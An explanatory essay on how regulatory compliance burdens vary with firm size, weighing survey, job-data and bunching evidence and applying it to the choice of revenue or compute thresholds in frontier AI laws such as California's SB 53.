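# How compliance costs fall across firm sizes, and what the evidence implies for frontier AI thresholds

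## What a compliance burden is and how it is measured

Firms spend money to comply with regulations such as emissions caps and, for listed companies, the requirement to publish audited accounts. Economists have long suspected that compliance costs small firms more, relative to their size, than large ones, and many lawmakers have responded by exempting firms below a certain size. In the United States, two federal statutes, from 1980 and 1996, require agencies to consider lighter treatment for small businesses when they write rules. Legislators now face the same problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They must decide which developers a law should cover, and whether to sort them by revenue, spending or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model).

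A firm's compliance cost is what it spends, in money and staff time, to obey a rule. Its compliance burden is that cost divided by a measure of the firm's size, such as revenue, wage bill or output. As firm size increases, the cost often rises while the burden falls. A bank with 50,000 employees will almost certainly spend more on compliance than a bank with 50, but its burden may be lower.

A compliance burden is regressive, a term from the study of taxes, if it is heavier for smaller firms than for larger ones. *The Income Tax Compliance Cost of Large and Mid-Size Businesses* (Slemrod and Venkatesh, 2002) cites a British survey from the 1980s of the cost of complying with corporation tax. Businesses with a turnover of up to £100,000 spent 0.79% of it on compliance, those between £100,000 and £1 million spent 0.15%, and those above £1 million spent 0.04%.

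Definitions of compliance cost vary slightly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2014) also includes what the government spends on administering and enforcing a rule in its guidance for officials who estimate these costs. Only the costs that firms pay matter for comparing firms, though firms may pass these on to customers through higher prices.

### Disclosure mandates and other rules

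A disclosure mandate requires a firm to report, document or publish information, while other rules require a firm to change its product or process. The OECD makes nearly the same distinction. It classifies the cost of supplying information, or of keeping it ready for an inspector, as an "administrative burden". Nearly all other costs of complying are "substantive compliance costs", such as new equipment, different materials, extra staff and outside consultants. Kosovo's Office of the Prime Minister (2024), in a report on a standard method for pricing paperwork, gives installing filters to meet environmental requirements as a typical substantive cost.

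The distinction between equipment costs and paperwork costs is not always clear. If a firm has to buy software to monitor its emissions in real time, the OECD counts the software as equipment, although its whole purpose is to produce information. US federal paperwork alone took up the equivalent of 3.2% of all working hours in an average year between 1980 and 2020, according to an estimate by the economist Joseph Kalmenovitz reported in the Kenan Institute's *Up to Code*.

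### Fixed cost, variable cost and the basic model

The cost of complying with a rule has a fixed part, which does not grow with the firm, and a variable part, which does. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004), an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, illustrates the split with an imaginary Federal Footwear Agency, which orders manufacturers to make basketball shoes that limit how high players can jump. Every manufacturer must find out what the order requires and redesign its shoes, which costs the same whether it sells a thousand pairs or a million. The extra material in each pair is a variable cost.

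Write F for the fixed cost per year, s for the firm's size and v for the variable cost per unit of size. The compliance cost C is then

C = F + v·s

and dividing by s gives the burden:

C/s = F/s + v

Suppose a rule has a fixed cost of $500,000 a year and a variable cost of 0.2% of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Fixed cost | Variable cost | Total cost | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $500,000 | $20,000 | $520,000 | 5.2% |
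| $100 million | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 | 0.7% |
| $1 billion | $500,000 | $2 million | $2.5 million | 0.25% |
| $10 billion | $500,000 | $20 million | $20.5 million | about 0.2% |

The largest firm pays about 39 times as much as the smallest, but its burden is about one twenty-fifth as large. Nearly all of the fall in burden happens at low revenues. The fixed and variable parts of the cost are equal at s = F/v, here $250 million in revenue, where the burden is 0.4%, twice the floor of 0.2%. Between $1 billion and $10 billion, the burden drops by only 0.045 percentage points. If the model is roughly right, a fixed cost of this size is serious for a firm with revenue in the low millions but makes almost no difference when comparing two very large firms.

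How much of the cost is fixed depends on the rule. Disclosure mandates tend to impose mostly fixed costs (F). A company must file a registration statement before it sells securities to the American public, and Bradford points out that much of the legal and accounting work is the same for an offering of $1 million as for one of $100 million, while the printing costs and filing fee grow. Rules that change a product or process may impose mostly variable costs (v), as with the shoe material, but they don't always. For example, a smokestack scrubber costs the same to install whatever the factory's output.

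Bradford notes several limits of this simplified model. A fixed cost is fixed only over some range, since a factory that grows enough will need a second smokestack and scrubber. The variable cost per unit can also fall with size, because a large firm can give the work to a full-time specialist, while a generalist at a small firm does it more slowly. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that large firms hire more such specialists than mid-sized and small ones. Small firms can also share fixed costs by using outside providers. Some, for instance, take a standardised pension plan from a provider that has spread the cost of designing it over many clients.

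F is a yearly figure, but some costs come only once, such as learning what the rule requires and setting up a system to meet it. A million dollars of set-up work comes to $100,000 a year for a firm that can spread it over ten years, but $500,000 a year for a start-up with two years of money in the bank.

Researchers who fit curves to data often use a different form:

C = A·s^b

If a firm of size s spends A·s^b on compliance, where A is a constant and b measures how fast the cost grows with size, its burden is A·s^(b−1). When b equals 1, cost is proportional to size and every firm carries the same burden. When b is below 1, the burden is regressive, falling as firms get larger, and when b is above 1, it rises with size. Slemrod and Venkatesh surveyed American businesses with at least $5 million in assets about their income-tax work and estimated b at about 0.50. On that estimate, a firm with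 four times the assets spends twice as much and carries half the burden.

For very large firms, the burden levels off at v under F + v·s but keeps falling toward zero with b at 0.50, which is hard to believe of any rule with a real variable cost. The F + v·s model implies a local value of b at each size, equal to v·s/(F + v·s). In the worked example, this is 0.04 at $10 million in revenue, 0.29 at $100 million and 0.98 at $10 billion. A single fitted b is therefore a kind of average over the firms in the sample, and it is risky to apply it to much larger or smaller firms.

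The choice of size measure can also change the measured burden, because two firms with equal revenue may have very different wage bills. If a start-up has raised a lot of money but has no sales yet, its burden can't be meaningfully expressed as a share of revenue, but it may be ordinary as a share of wages.

### Why burdens differ with size

Fixed costs are only one reason compliance burdens differ by firm size. *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?* (Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian, 2013) distinguishes three. Statutory asymmetry arises because the law exempts some firms or sets them lighter requirements, enforcement asymmetry because regulators pursue some firms more than others, and compliance asymmetry because compliance has fixed costs.

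Statutory asymmetries usually take the form of a size threshold, a level of employees, revenue, market value or another measure above which a rule applies. The Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, covers only employers with at least 15 workers. Some laws set several thresholds, creating tiers of firms with different duties. When Bradford wrote, the US securities regulator had a lighter registration form for small businesses alongside the full one.

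Exemptions and lax enforcement can cancel or even reverse the effect of fixed costs. If the rule in the table exempted firms with less than $50 million in revenue, a firm with $10 million would have a burden of zero instead of 5.2%. A firm just over the threshold would have the heaviest burden, 1.2%, and the burden would decline towards 0.2% as revenue rose. Someone who compared only the smallest firms with the largest would conclude that the rule burdens large firms more.

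Weak enforcement can have the same effect even when the law has no exemption. Suppose inspectors rarely visit firms with $10 million in revenue, and only one in ten of them complies. Those that comply still pay 5.2%, but the average burden in the group is 0.52%, which is less than the 0.7% that firms with $100 million in revenue pay if all of them comply.

Becker and colleagues found that 51% of American factories with fewer than 50 employees reported no spending on running pollution controls, against 5% of those with 1,000 or more. Overall, spending per dollar of output rose with factory size. They inferred from this net result that exemptions, weaker enforcement or both help small factories more than fixed costs hurt them, but they did not measure the three effects separately.

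A measured burden therefore shows only which firms pay more under the current rules, including any exemptions. To choose a threshold, a legislator needs to know what a small firm would pay if the rule applied to it in full. Bradford calls cost comparisons between exempt and covered firms "virtually meaningless" for this reason. If the measured burden is the same for all firm sizes, fixed costs may be small, or they may be large but offset by exemptions for small firms.

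### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct approach is to ask firms what they spend. Their answers can cover everything from wages to outside lawyers, and can be specific to one rule. But firms have little reason to keep careful records of compliance spending and, as Bradford notes, a political reason to overstate it. It is also hard to separate the cost of a rule from work the firm would have done anyway, especially in small firms without an accounting department. Slemrod and Venkatesh ran into most of these problems when they surveyed companies and tax professionals. For companies with assets between $10 million and $250 million, the professionals' estimates of the price of outside help were far lower than the companies' own, in some cases about a third as high. Many companies also reported asset sizes that did not match the tax authority's records. Adjusting for the mismatch reduced the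 estimated average compliance cost from $254,451 to $134,954.

Regulators' own forecasts are no more reliable, because an agency that wants to adopt a rule has a motive to underestimate its cost. Some agencies also assume that costs are proportional to firm size, which fixes b at 1 and rules out finding a regressive burden.

Other researchers infer staff time from job data. Trebbi and colleagues scored 19,636 work tasks in a US government database by how closely they relate to regulation, and combined the scores into one for each occupation. They then applied the occupation scores to wage records from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002–2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to regulatory work. The average was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined such work. This method doesn't require firms to estimate anything, and the records cover both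 very small and very large firms.

The method misses outside services, one-off set-up costs, structures such as reinforced walls, and the investments that firms give up. Trebbi and colleagues defend leaving out outside services by citing industry surveys in which outside advisers accounted for 2.8% of compliance costs in the securities industry and 8.7% in manufacturing. But the share was 24.8% in Slemrod and Venkatesh's survey of income-tax work, so the size of the gap depends on the rule. Job data are also unlikely to count the time an owner spends filling in forms in the evening as regulatory work, which probably affects the smallest firms most.

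Estimates of total compliance costs also depend heavily on which tasks a researcher counts. *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity* (Andrews, Turban and Tyros, 2026) used a similar method and estimated these costs at 4.0% of US wages in 2012 and 4.2% in 2024, about three times the lowest figure from Trebbi and colleagues. Comparisons between firms of different sizes within one study are more reliable than the totals.

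Compliance burdens can also be inferred from how firms avoid thresholds. If a firm stops at 49 employees because a rule starts at 50, the rule would burden it more than the extra growth is worth. Economists look for bunching, an excess of firms just below the threshold. This method does not rely on questionnaire answers, which firms can exaggerate, and it captures burdens that accountants would not list, such as the owner's irritation. But it only covers firms near the threshold, and it cannot separate the effects of several rules that start at the same size. Some firms also stay small only on paper, by splitting in two or under-reporting. A rule can be burdensome without causing bunching, because a firm with a lot to gain from growing will cross the threshold anyway.

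The last kind of evidence is outcomes, such as how many firms enter a market, how much investors put into them, and how productive they are. Only outcomes can reveal the firms that a rule stopped from starting. Becker and colleagues found no cost disadvantage among existing small plants, but they note that new plants often face stricter rules and that the expense of the equipment may keep small newcomers out. The OECD's *Time for a regulatory reset* (2025) compared changes within US states between 2012 and 2023, and linked the average rise in compliance costs to a fall of 0.4 percentage points in young firms' share of employment.

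Many things besides a rule can affect outcomes such as investment. Difference-in-differences estimates the rule's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. If investment falls by 12% in the firms a new rule covers and by 5% in similar firms it doesn't cover, the estimated effect of the rule is the remaining 7 points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have moved together. Even if that assumption holds, the estimate doesn't show why investment fell. Compliance costs could explain the drop, but so could fear of fines or the end of a business model that lawmakers wanted to stop.

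## Four views of who bears the cost of regulation

Almost everyone who argues about compliance costs accepts that part of the cost is fixed. They disagree about how big that part is, whether exemptions already spare small firms from paying it, and whether size should matter at all when a small firm can do great harm. Most hold a version of one of four views.

### Fixed costs favour large firms

Small-business advocates, manufacturers' groups and venture investors argue that fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms. A firm with 25 employees has to do some of the same compliance work as a firm with 250, with much less revenue to pay for it. It must then charge more or earn less than its larger rivals, and some small firms close or never open. These groups therefore want lawmakers to exempt small firms or write fewer rules. *The Cost of Federal Regulation to the U.S. Economy* (Crain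 and Crain, 2023), a study for the National Association of Manufacturers, is the source of the comparison between 25 and 250 employees. It put regulatory costs per employee 20% higher in firms with fewer than 50 workers than in firms with 100 or more.

Casey Mulligan made the case as chief counsel of the Office of Advocacy, which Congress created in 1976 to represent small businesses inside the US government. In *Trump's Regulatory Rollback* (2025), his testimony to a Senate committee, he claimed that agencies had adopted many rules "at the behest of big businesses and special interests". One of his examples was a proposed workplace heat rule, which the safety regulator estimated would cost small employers and other small organisations about $8.2 billion a year. Mulligan's office said this was too low, partly because the regulator had underestimated the work of learning the rule and designing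 a programme to comply. He called these "precisely the types of costs that put small entities at a competitive disadvantage".

Investors make the same argument about AI. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) predict that start-ups will have to divert money from their products to compliance and that a few large companies will dominate the market. They want lawmakers to base thresholds on revenue rather than training compute.

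Mulligan claims that large companies ask for more regulation. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, explain why they might. A rule with a high fixed cost reduces every firm's profit, but it also drives out the least profitable firms, and the survivors pick up their customers. For a large enough firm, the gain exceeds the cost. If complying costs $500,000, a company that takes in $2 million a year may go under, while one that takes in $200 billion will barely notice. A large firm should still oppose a rule that adds to the cost of each unit, such as an excise tax, because its size doesn't help it there.

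Macedoni and Weinberger used machine learning to classify over 20,000 lobbying reports by whether the firm supported or opposed stricter rules. Firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 points more likely to support them than firms at the 25th, and the link between size and support was strongest in industries where compliance costs are mostly fixed. This is good evidence that larger firms are more likely to want stricter rules, but weaker evidence that they get them. More small firms close in industries where regulation increases, but Macedoni and Weinberger accept that this doesn't prove regulation is the cause.

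People who hold this view disagree about the remedy. *Champagne Regulations on a Beer Budget*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, concedes that exemptions for small businesses "act as a tax on their growth". It proposes that Congress make agencies choose whichever option burdens small firms least. Andreessen Horowitz would also rather avoid size thresholds. Its *What counts as an AI startup* advises "Regulate harmful use, not size", so a revenue threshold appears to be its second choice.

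### Exemptions have already shifted the burden

Some economists of regulation accept that compliance has a fixed cost but think that small firms mostly escape it. Trebbi and colleagues, who estimated compliance spending from job data, note that American law exempts small businesses from many requirements, a practice known as regulatory tiering. A growing firm takes on new duties at each threshold, often before it is big enough to hire specialists who could do the work cheaply. Mid-sized firms should therefore bear the heaviest burden. In their data, the burden peaks at about 500 employees.

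Trebbi, Simkovic and Zhang (2024) write in their Fortune commentary, *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses*, that "the smallest firms do not bear the greatest burden, nor do the largest". They conclude that mid-sized firms need the relief, through tax cuts or the repeal of rules with little public benefit. They would also like regulators to test rules on a sample of firms before applying them to everyone, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once did with a rule on share-price increments.

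Becker and colleagues suspected that exemptions, weak enforcement or both explain the light burden of pollution control on small factories. Trebbi and colleagues tested both explanations on economy-wide data and found that fixed costs and tiering could explain the hump, but differences in enforcement could not. Lax enforcement may still lighten the burden of environmental rules on small firms, but that explanation has less support than exemptions do.

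Mulligan and Trebbi and colleagues disagree less than they appear to. Mulligan mostly discusses what a rule would cost small firms if it applied to them, while Trebbi and colleagues measure what firms spend after exemptions. If small firms have a light burden only because the law exempts them, that is an argument for keeping the exemptions. Trebbi and colleagues also acknowledge that set-up costs, which their method misses, may be a substantial barrier to new firms.

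### The cost is modest and the protection is valuable

Defenders of investor protection ask what the public loses when a small firm is exempt from a rule. Their standard example is section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The section requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on management's claims about internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. In 2019, the SEC proposed exempting more small companies, and Commissioner Robert Jackson dissented.

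Jackson wrote in *Statement on Proposed Amendments to Sarbanes Oxley 404(b) Accelerated Filer Definition* (2019) that "while paying auditors isn't free, neither is fraud". He argued that fraud is most likely and most harmful in fast-growing companies, so the audit may be most valuable at the firms where it is most burdensome. Without it, investors have to check for fraud themselves or demand higher returns, which makes raising money more expensive for the company. He also thought the cost of the audit had fallen since regulators issued new guidance for auditors. If he is right, exempting these companies from the audit saves them little and costs investors a lot.

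The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (AFREF), an advocacy group, made the same case in July 2026 against a much broader SEC proposal, which would exempt 81% of public companies from the audit and from various disclosures. AFREF (2026) blames the high early costs on a temporary shortage of audit services. It cites research by the legal scholar John Coates, who put the average extra cost of the audit at about $350,000 by 2012 for companies worth less than $10 billion. But that average covers companies of very different sizes. A cost of $350,000 is 0.035% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales and 1.75% for one with $20 million, so the audit's cost may be modest for most listed companies but still a problem for the smallest.

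Other opponents of exemptions care more about growth than about fraud. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, thinks policies favouring small businesses over large, productive ones raise prices and limit innovation. ITIF (2024) urged Congress to adopt "firm-size neutrality in all its policies".

The argument about lost protection also applies to privacy law. A company with ten employees can hold the medical records of a million people, and a leak would harm them as much as a leak from a hospital chain.

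### Rules should follow risk

Many advocates of frontier AI rules argue that the harm a model can do depends on its capabilities, and that the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may have had no dealings with the company that trained it. If a small company can build a model capable of such harm, they say, exempting it because of its size defeats the purpose of the law. They conclude that the rules should apply to the models that pose the risk, whoever makes them.

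*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) was written by a group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. The group proposed that a developer's obligations should be "commensurate with the associated risk". It also warned that thresholds based on features of the developer, such as headcount, "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Commenting on a draft of the report, Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that the challenges "emerge from the unique characteristics of the models themselves, not their creators".

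SB 53, the frontier AI bill that California passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, objects that a model trained with that much computing power "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The critic thinks that the risks are small and that the bill isn't worth its costs for firms of any size, but finds the exemption inconsistent for legislators who do fear the models. The legislators seem to have seen the problem, since they warn in their findings, archived in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

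Few of these advocates want to regulate every small developer, though. Most favour training compute as the trigger because it tracks capability and large training runs are expensive. A compute threshold can therefore identify risky models "without burdening small companies, academic institutions, and individual researchers", in the words of the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities instead would be "a death knell for many startups", according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. Arnold and Bernardo even suggest that lawmakers consider exemptions or lighter duties for small businesses.

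This solution works only while dangerous models are expensive to train. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's compute threshold, although in US government tests they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar American models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also want rules to follow risk, but they think much of it comes from how a company operates, including how well it guards its algorithms and screens its staff. They suggest regulating any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, which would exempt small companies. So people who agree that rules should follow risk can still recommend a size threshold.

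### Four questions that divide the views

The most basic disagreement is whether compliance takes a smaller share of revenue at larger firms. The best test is a rule that covers firms of every size and that regulators enforce evenly. If small firms spent no larger a share of their revenue on it than large ones, small-business advocates would lose their main premise. Trebbi and colleagues would be wrong that the burden peaks at mid-sized firms if a fuller count, including set-up costs, outside lawyers and the owner's own time, showed that the smallest firms carry the heaviest burden. The claim that costs are modest would look weak if a rule still took several per cent of small firms' revenue ten years after it came in.

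The second question is whether rules reduce entry and investment by young firms, and whether compliance cost is the reason. If investment fell just as much in firms with very little compliance work, fear of fines or the loss of a business model would be a better explanation than cost. AFREF expects disclosure rules to help young companies raise money, because investors pay less for shares in companies they know less about. It cites research finding that newly listed companies that used lighter disclosure rules sold their shares at a larger discount. Evidence that exempt companies raise money on better terms than similar companies under the full rules would count against AFREF and Jackson.

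People also disagree about whether thresholds solve the problem or replace it with another, since an exemption helps the firms below the line but gives them a reason to stay there. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* cites evidence of firms clustering below thresholds in the United States, France and Italy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers expect AI developers to do the same under SB 53. If many firms stop growing at a threshold, the case for exemptions is weaker.

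Jackson found no bunching of firms just below the audit threshold in 2017, and the economist Dhammika Dharmapala found almost none after 2010 in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*. Both took this as a sign that the rule isn't very costly. If a rule is too cheap to be worth avoiding, an exemption from it can't distort growth much either. Defenders of the audit can still argue that the exemption removes protection, but they can't easily argue that it also holds firms back.

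The fourth question is whether this evidence applies to frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and these spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their systems. A fixed compliance cost of $500,000 a year would be 0.5% of the cost of one $100 million training run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that companies already produce much of the information that a transparency law would require. Both points suggest that the burden on frontier developers is lighter than the evidence on ordinary small firms would imply.

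But a developer can also build a capable model cheaply by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, warns that such models can inherit much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of its cost. A small company that builds one could face the same heavy compliance burden as a small firm in any other industry, and its model might still be dangerous. If dangerous capabilities appear only in the models of the biggest spenders, a size threshold would cover the right developers, and the case for abandoning size as a criterion would be much weaker. A single dangerous model from a company below the revenue and spending thresholds would be strong evidence for abandoning it.

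## Economy-wide estimates by firm size

Two research teams that estimated compliance burdens across the American economy disagree about small firms. Trebbi and colleagues find that the smallest firms carry the lightest burden, while Crain and Crain find that small firms carry the heaviest. Much of the disagreement comes from which costs each team counted and how it assigned them to firms of different sizes.

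### An index built from job titles

Trebbi and colleagues scored work tasks using a government database that describes each occupation in about 22 short task statements. They searched the statements for "regulation", "regulations" and "regulatory", and then for 34 looser terms such as "statute", "permit" and "compliance". They read the matches and removed the false ones, such as those where "code" meant software, which left 829 of the 19,636 statements.

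Each of these tasks has a weight between 0 and 1. A task that explicitly mentions regulation starts at 1, and one that matches only a looser term starts at 0.75. The weight is lower if the task also covers other subjects. One health-care task involves keeping up with six things, including government regulations, so its weight is one sixth.

An occupation's score is the average weight of its tasks, with important tasks counting for more. Compliance officers have the highest score, 0.343, meaning about 34% of their working time goes to regulation. The rest goes to tasks the economists did not count, such as maintaining equipment. About two thirds of occupations score zero.

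The last step applies these scores to a government wage survey to calculate the index, which is the share of a firm's wage bill that pays for regulatory work. For example, a firm might have one compliance officer who earns $70,000 and 19 other workers who each earn $40,000. If the compliance officer's occupation scores 0.343 and the others score zero, the firm spends 0.343 × $70,000, or about $24,000, on regulatory work. Its wage bill is $830,000, so its index is 2.9%.

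This strict count gives the lower estimate, 1.34% of the average firm's wage bill. The upper estimate, 3.33%, counts every matching task in full and adds tax work. The national total for 2014 ranges from $79 billion on the strict count to $239 billion on the broad one, which also includes law and accounting firms. Adding equipment raises the broad total to $289 billion.

The index seems to track real changes in regulation. It rose sharply among credit card issuers after a 2009 law limited their fees, but stayed flat among other non-bank lenders. In oil and gas extraction, it fell after Congress loosened environmental rules in 2005 and rose again after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

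### The peak at 500 employees

Firms with one or two employees spend about 1.1% of their wage bill on regulatory work. That share rises to about 1.67% for firms near 500 employees, then falls for larger firms. Trebbi and colleagues estimate that the peak is about 47% above the share for the smallest firms and 18% above the share for the largest, so the largest firms' share is still about a quarter higher than the smallest firms'.

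The pattern is clear in finance, retail and other services but weaker in manufacturing and utilities. It also appears among firms that operate in only one state, so the cost of dealing with several states' laws can't fully explain it.

A firm's burden may not rise this much as it grows. Trebbi and colleagues' coefficients imply that the burden rises by about 0.72% of the wage bill between the smallest firms and the peak. The rise is about 0.51% when they compare firms only within the same industry and year, and only about 0.14%, or a tenth of the starting burden, when they follow the same firms over time. Measurement error may explain some of this drop, because the survey often misses some of a firm's workplaces and so understates its size. But most of the peak probably reflects differences between firms, so growing from 20 employees to 500 probably would not raise a firm's burden by half.

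Trebbi and colleagues attribute the fall beyond 500 employees to specialisation. The share of regulatory work done by the 25 most regulation-heavy occupations almost triples from firms with 50 employees to firms with 5,000.

The economists used data from 12 federal agencies to conclude that exemptions, not weak enforcement, explain the rise below 500 employees. They measured legal requirements by the compliance hours each agency's rules added or removed over three-year periods, and enforcement by the number of regulatory staff each agency employed. They estimated each industry's exposure to each agency by comparing the wording of its workers' tasks with the wording of the agency's rules. Economists call this a shift-share method because it combines a national shift with each industry's share of exposure to it.

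They next checked whether firms' spending on each regulatory task responded more to new requirements or to new enforcement staff. About 49% of tasks responded more to requirements and 16% more to enforcement, and they split the rest evenly between the two. Compliance takes up 0.57 percentage points more of the wage bill at firms at the peak than at the smallest firms, and requirement-driven tasks account for 0.55 points of that gap. Spending on enforcement-driven tasks hardly varies with size. Firms with at least 750 employees also respond almost twice as strongly to new requirements as firms with fewer than 20, as one would expect if the law exempts many small firms.

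This is decent evidence for exemptions, but it does not rule out weak enforcement. The method classifies tasks and can't show why a firm does less of them. If a small firm ignores a safety rule because no inspector visits, it will also spend less on learning and following safety rules, and the method would class that as a difference in requirements.

### What the index leaves out

Small omissions from the index, such as an outside adviser's fee or the owner's unpaid hours, could change the result for the smallest firms. The average wage in the sample is about $43,700, so a firm with two employees has a wage bill of about $87,500. The gap between this firm and the peak is 0.57% of the wage bill, or about $500 a year, which is less than many accountants would charge for a few hours' work. For a firm with 500 employees, the same percentage is about $125,000.

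Large firms have uncounted costs too, so leaving these costs out hides a regressive burden only if they weigh more on small firms. The evidence on this is mixed. In Crain and Crain's survey of manufacturers, 50% of firms with fewer than 50 employees hired outside advisers for help complying with federal rules, compared with 68% of firms with 100 or more. But executives accounted for 19% of staff compliance time at small firms and only 1% at large firms. The index gives a manager the same score at a firm of 5 people as at a firm of 5,000, so it probably undercounts compliance work in small firms.

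Trebbi and colleagues used 14 million job advertisements to test whether the index understates small firms' regulatory work. Within the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large ones, with a peak at around 800 employees. This suggests the index does not understate the regulatory work of small firms' hired staff, but it provides little evidence about owners, who do not advertise their own jobs. The index's omissions could plausibly erase the smallest firms' advantage, although nobody has measured whether they do.

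### A study that allocates a national total

Crain and Crain work in the opposite direction. They estimate the total cost of federal regulation in 2022, $3.079 trillion, assign $1.718 trillion of it to businesses and divide that among firms by size. The result is an average of $12,800 per employee:

| Cost per employee, 2022 | Under 50 employees | 50–99 employees | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
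| Economic rules | $5,600 | $8,300 | $8,500 |
| Environmental rules | $6,000 | $2,300 | $1,800 |
| Tax compliance | $1,900 | $2,200 | $1,000 |
| Workplace safety and homeland security | $1,200 | $1,000 | $800 |
| All federal rules | $14,700 | $13,800 | $12,200 |
| All except environmental | $8,700 | $11,500 | $10,400 |

The last row subtracts environmental costs from the total. Without them, small firms pay less per employee than large ones, and firms with 50 to 99 employees pay the most.

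Crain and Crain derive the environmental figures from an estimate that costs per employee fall by 0.43% when a firm's headcount rises by 1%. This corresponds to b = 0.57 in C = A·s^b, close to the 0.50 that Slemrod and Venkatesh found for income tax. But Becker and colleagues, using a government survey of pollution abatement costs, found that spending per dollar of output rose with factory size. The claim that regulation as a whole costs small firms more per employee therefore depends on a contested estimate for one kind of rule.

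Economic rules, which govern matters such as pricing, credit and trade, are the largest category. Crain and Crain estimated their cost from cross-country data rather than from firms' spending. They compared GDP per person in 36 countries with a business school's rating of how well each country's regulation supports competitiveness. They calculated that the US economy would be $1.98 trillion larger if the country's rating almost matched those of the top five, and treated that difference as a cost of regulation. They assumed that businesses bear half of this cost, because they had no data on the split. They then estimated how much of the cost small firms escape through exemptions and moved that amount to larger firms in proportion to employment.

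Most of this estimate is lost output rather than money that firms spend to obey rules, so it isn't a compliance cost in the usual sense. Its distribution across firm sizes follows from the assumptions. The figures of $5,600 for small firms and $8,500 for large ones aren't evidence that exemptions work, because the calculation already includes an allowance for exemptions.

Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards (2018) raised a related objection, calling the robustness of several earlier studies "debatable", including the 2014 edition of Crain and Crain's. They said the studies either lacked a good measure of which firms regulation affects or extrapolated from one industry to the whole economy. Their paper, *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, is a working paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that often criticises regulation.

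Crain and Crain defend their broad approach by arguing that official tallies omit most rules, including those of independent agencies such as the SEC. They also point out that their national allocation and a survey of 283 members of the National Association of Manufacturers both produced a cost of about $349 billion for manufacturing.

The match is weaker support than it looks, because the survey figure covers only in-house compliance staff, while the allocation also includes lost output, so the two have no reason to agree. The survey's result for small firms is also implausible. It implies that manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees spend about $140 billion a year on compliance staff, but the study's table puts their entire payroll at $106 billion. Benefits could explain part of the gap, but no industry can spend its whole payroll on compliance. The small firms that answered were probably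 much larger than the average small manufacturer, which has about nine employees.

### Regulation and the number of small firms

Chambers and colleagues tested whether small firms disappear when regulation grows, rather than measuring costs. They measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in the federal code and uses machine learning to estimate which industries each restriction affects. They compared the annual growth of these restrictions in each industry with the growth in the number of firms from 1998 to 2015, controlling for unemployment and the business cycle.

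A 10% increase in an industry's restrictions was associated with about 0.57% fewer firms with under five employees, and about 0.42% fewer among all firms with under 500. There was no statistically significant change in the number of larger firms. The declines were steeper, between 1.00% and 1.54%, in industries where restrictions had grown faster than average for two years, and employment at large firms also fell in those industries.

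Many of the mid-sized firms that Trebbi and colleagues consider most burdened have fewer than 500 employees, so a decline in that category fits either view. The decline among the very smallest firms is harder to reconcile with their index, because these firms have the lightest measured burden. They may close, or never open, because of set-up costs and owners' time, which the index omits.

Something other than compliance costs may also explain the result. Regulators may add rules to an industry that is consolidating for other reasons, and a four-person firm that hires a fifth worker leaves the smallest size group without closing. Chambers and colleagues could not measure exemptions, although they argue that even an exempt firm has to read a rule to learn that it is exempt.

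Word counts are also a crude measure of regulation. Trebbi and colleagues found that RegData's count of restrictions on oil and gas extraction rose after the 2005 law that loosened them, because exemptions also contain restrictive words.

The measured effect is small in any case. Restrictions grew by an average of 3.8% a year over the period, which implies about 0.2% fewer of the smallest firms each year. The American Action Forum, a policy group that campaigns for lighter regulation, reports a much larger effect, in which a 10% increase in an industry's regulatory costs goes with 3% to 6% fewer small and mid-sized businesses and 2% to 3% more large ones. The difference between measuring costs and counting restrictive words probably doesn't explain a gap this large on its own.

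### Agreement and missing data

The estimates agree that very large firms have an advantage over mid-sized ones. Trebbi and colleagues find this advantage in wages, and Crain and Crain find lower costs per employee at firms with more than 100 workers than at those with 50 to 99. The evidence on the number of firms is at least consistent with this.

The disagreement is about firms with fewer than 50 employees. Settling it would require data on what those firms spend on outside advisers and how many hours their owners spend on compliance. The government could collect both in the wage survey that Trebbi and colleagues used. Because that survey already covers firms of every size, the answers would show whether these uncounted costs are large enough to reverse the pattern.

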